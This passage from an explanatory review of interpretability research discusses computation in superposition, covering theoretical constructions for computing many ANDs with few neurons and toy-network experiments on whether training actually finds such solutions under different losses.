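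One of their methods sends the inputs for each AND to an assigned set of neurons, and the sets for different ANDs overlap. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and colleagues later found signs of this method in the weights of small networks trained on such tasks. This suggests that gradient descent can find at least part of the construction.

Adler and Shavit's limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs. Hänni and colleagues' layer computes about m²/2 ANDs with roughly √m neurons, and Shi and colleagues explain that the apparent conflict with the limit comes from a difference in tasks. Hänni and colleagues compute the same complete set of ANDs every time, so the parameters don't have to specify which ones. A single regular function like this may need far fewer parameters. Hänni and colleagues also don't count the information needed to store a readout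 direction for each pair.

Language models have to learn many specific combinations that follow no simple rule, so their parameter count is probably the more relevant limit. This also means we can't infer how many features a model computes from the number of directions that fit in its residual stream.

### Whether trained toy networks compute in superposition

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to show training doing so in a network that had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. A simple solution is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than that solution, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

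*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network stored its inputs along random directions that were not quite perpendicular, so they interfered with each other, and a connection around the neurons passed this interference to the output. This was equivalent to training the neurons on a target of each ReLU plus a small linear mixture of the other inputs.

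When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixture and continued training on clean targets, the network immediately lost its advantage and returned to the error of the simple solution. The advantage also grew with the strength of the mixture, up to a point. The network had mainly learned to reproduce the strongest patterns in the mixture, so its lower error was not evidence that it could compute more ReLUs.

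In a follow-up with the same senior author, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a different result by changing the training loss. They removed the connection that caused the mixture and trained on the fourth power of the error. With two inputs active on average, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well, while the simple solution's loss was about 28 times as high. Exponents from 2.5 to 8 led to similar solutions, but with squared error the network still computed only half of the functions.

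The trained network resembled the random-subset construction of Hänni and colleagues. Each input activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 inputs. To test this explanation, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the neuron values produced by one input and moved them to the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the network's strongest output switched to the one for the second input. They also rebuilt the network from its pattern of connections and three fitted numbers, and its loss was only 13 percent higher than the original's.

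The network therefore computed two functions per neuron, but only approximately. Because inputs share neurons, an active input affects the outputs of inactive ones, and the network limits this interference by making all its outputs too small. Shi and colleagues report an average response of about 81 percent of the correct one. Networks trained on average squared error could usably compute 50 functions, while a loss that penalises large errors gave 100 less accurate ones. The experiment doesn't test how far the number of functions could rise, or whether a later layer could use the outputs without first reducing their errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether networks with several layers learn anything like error correction.
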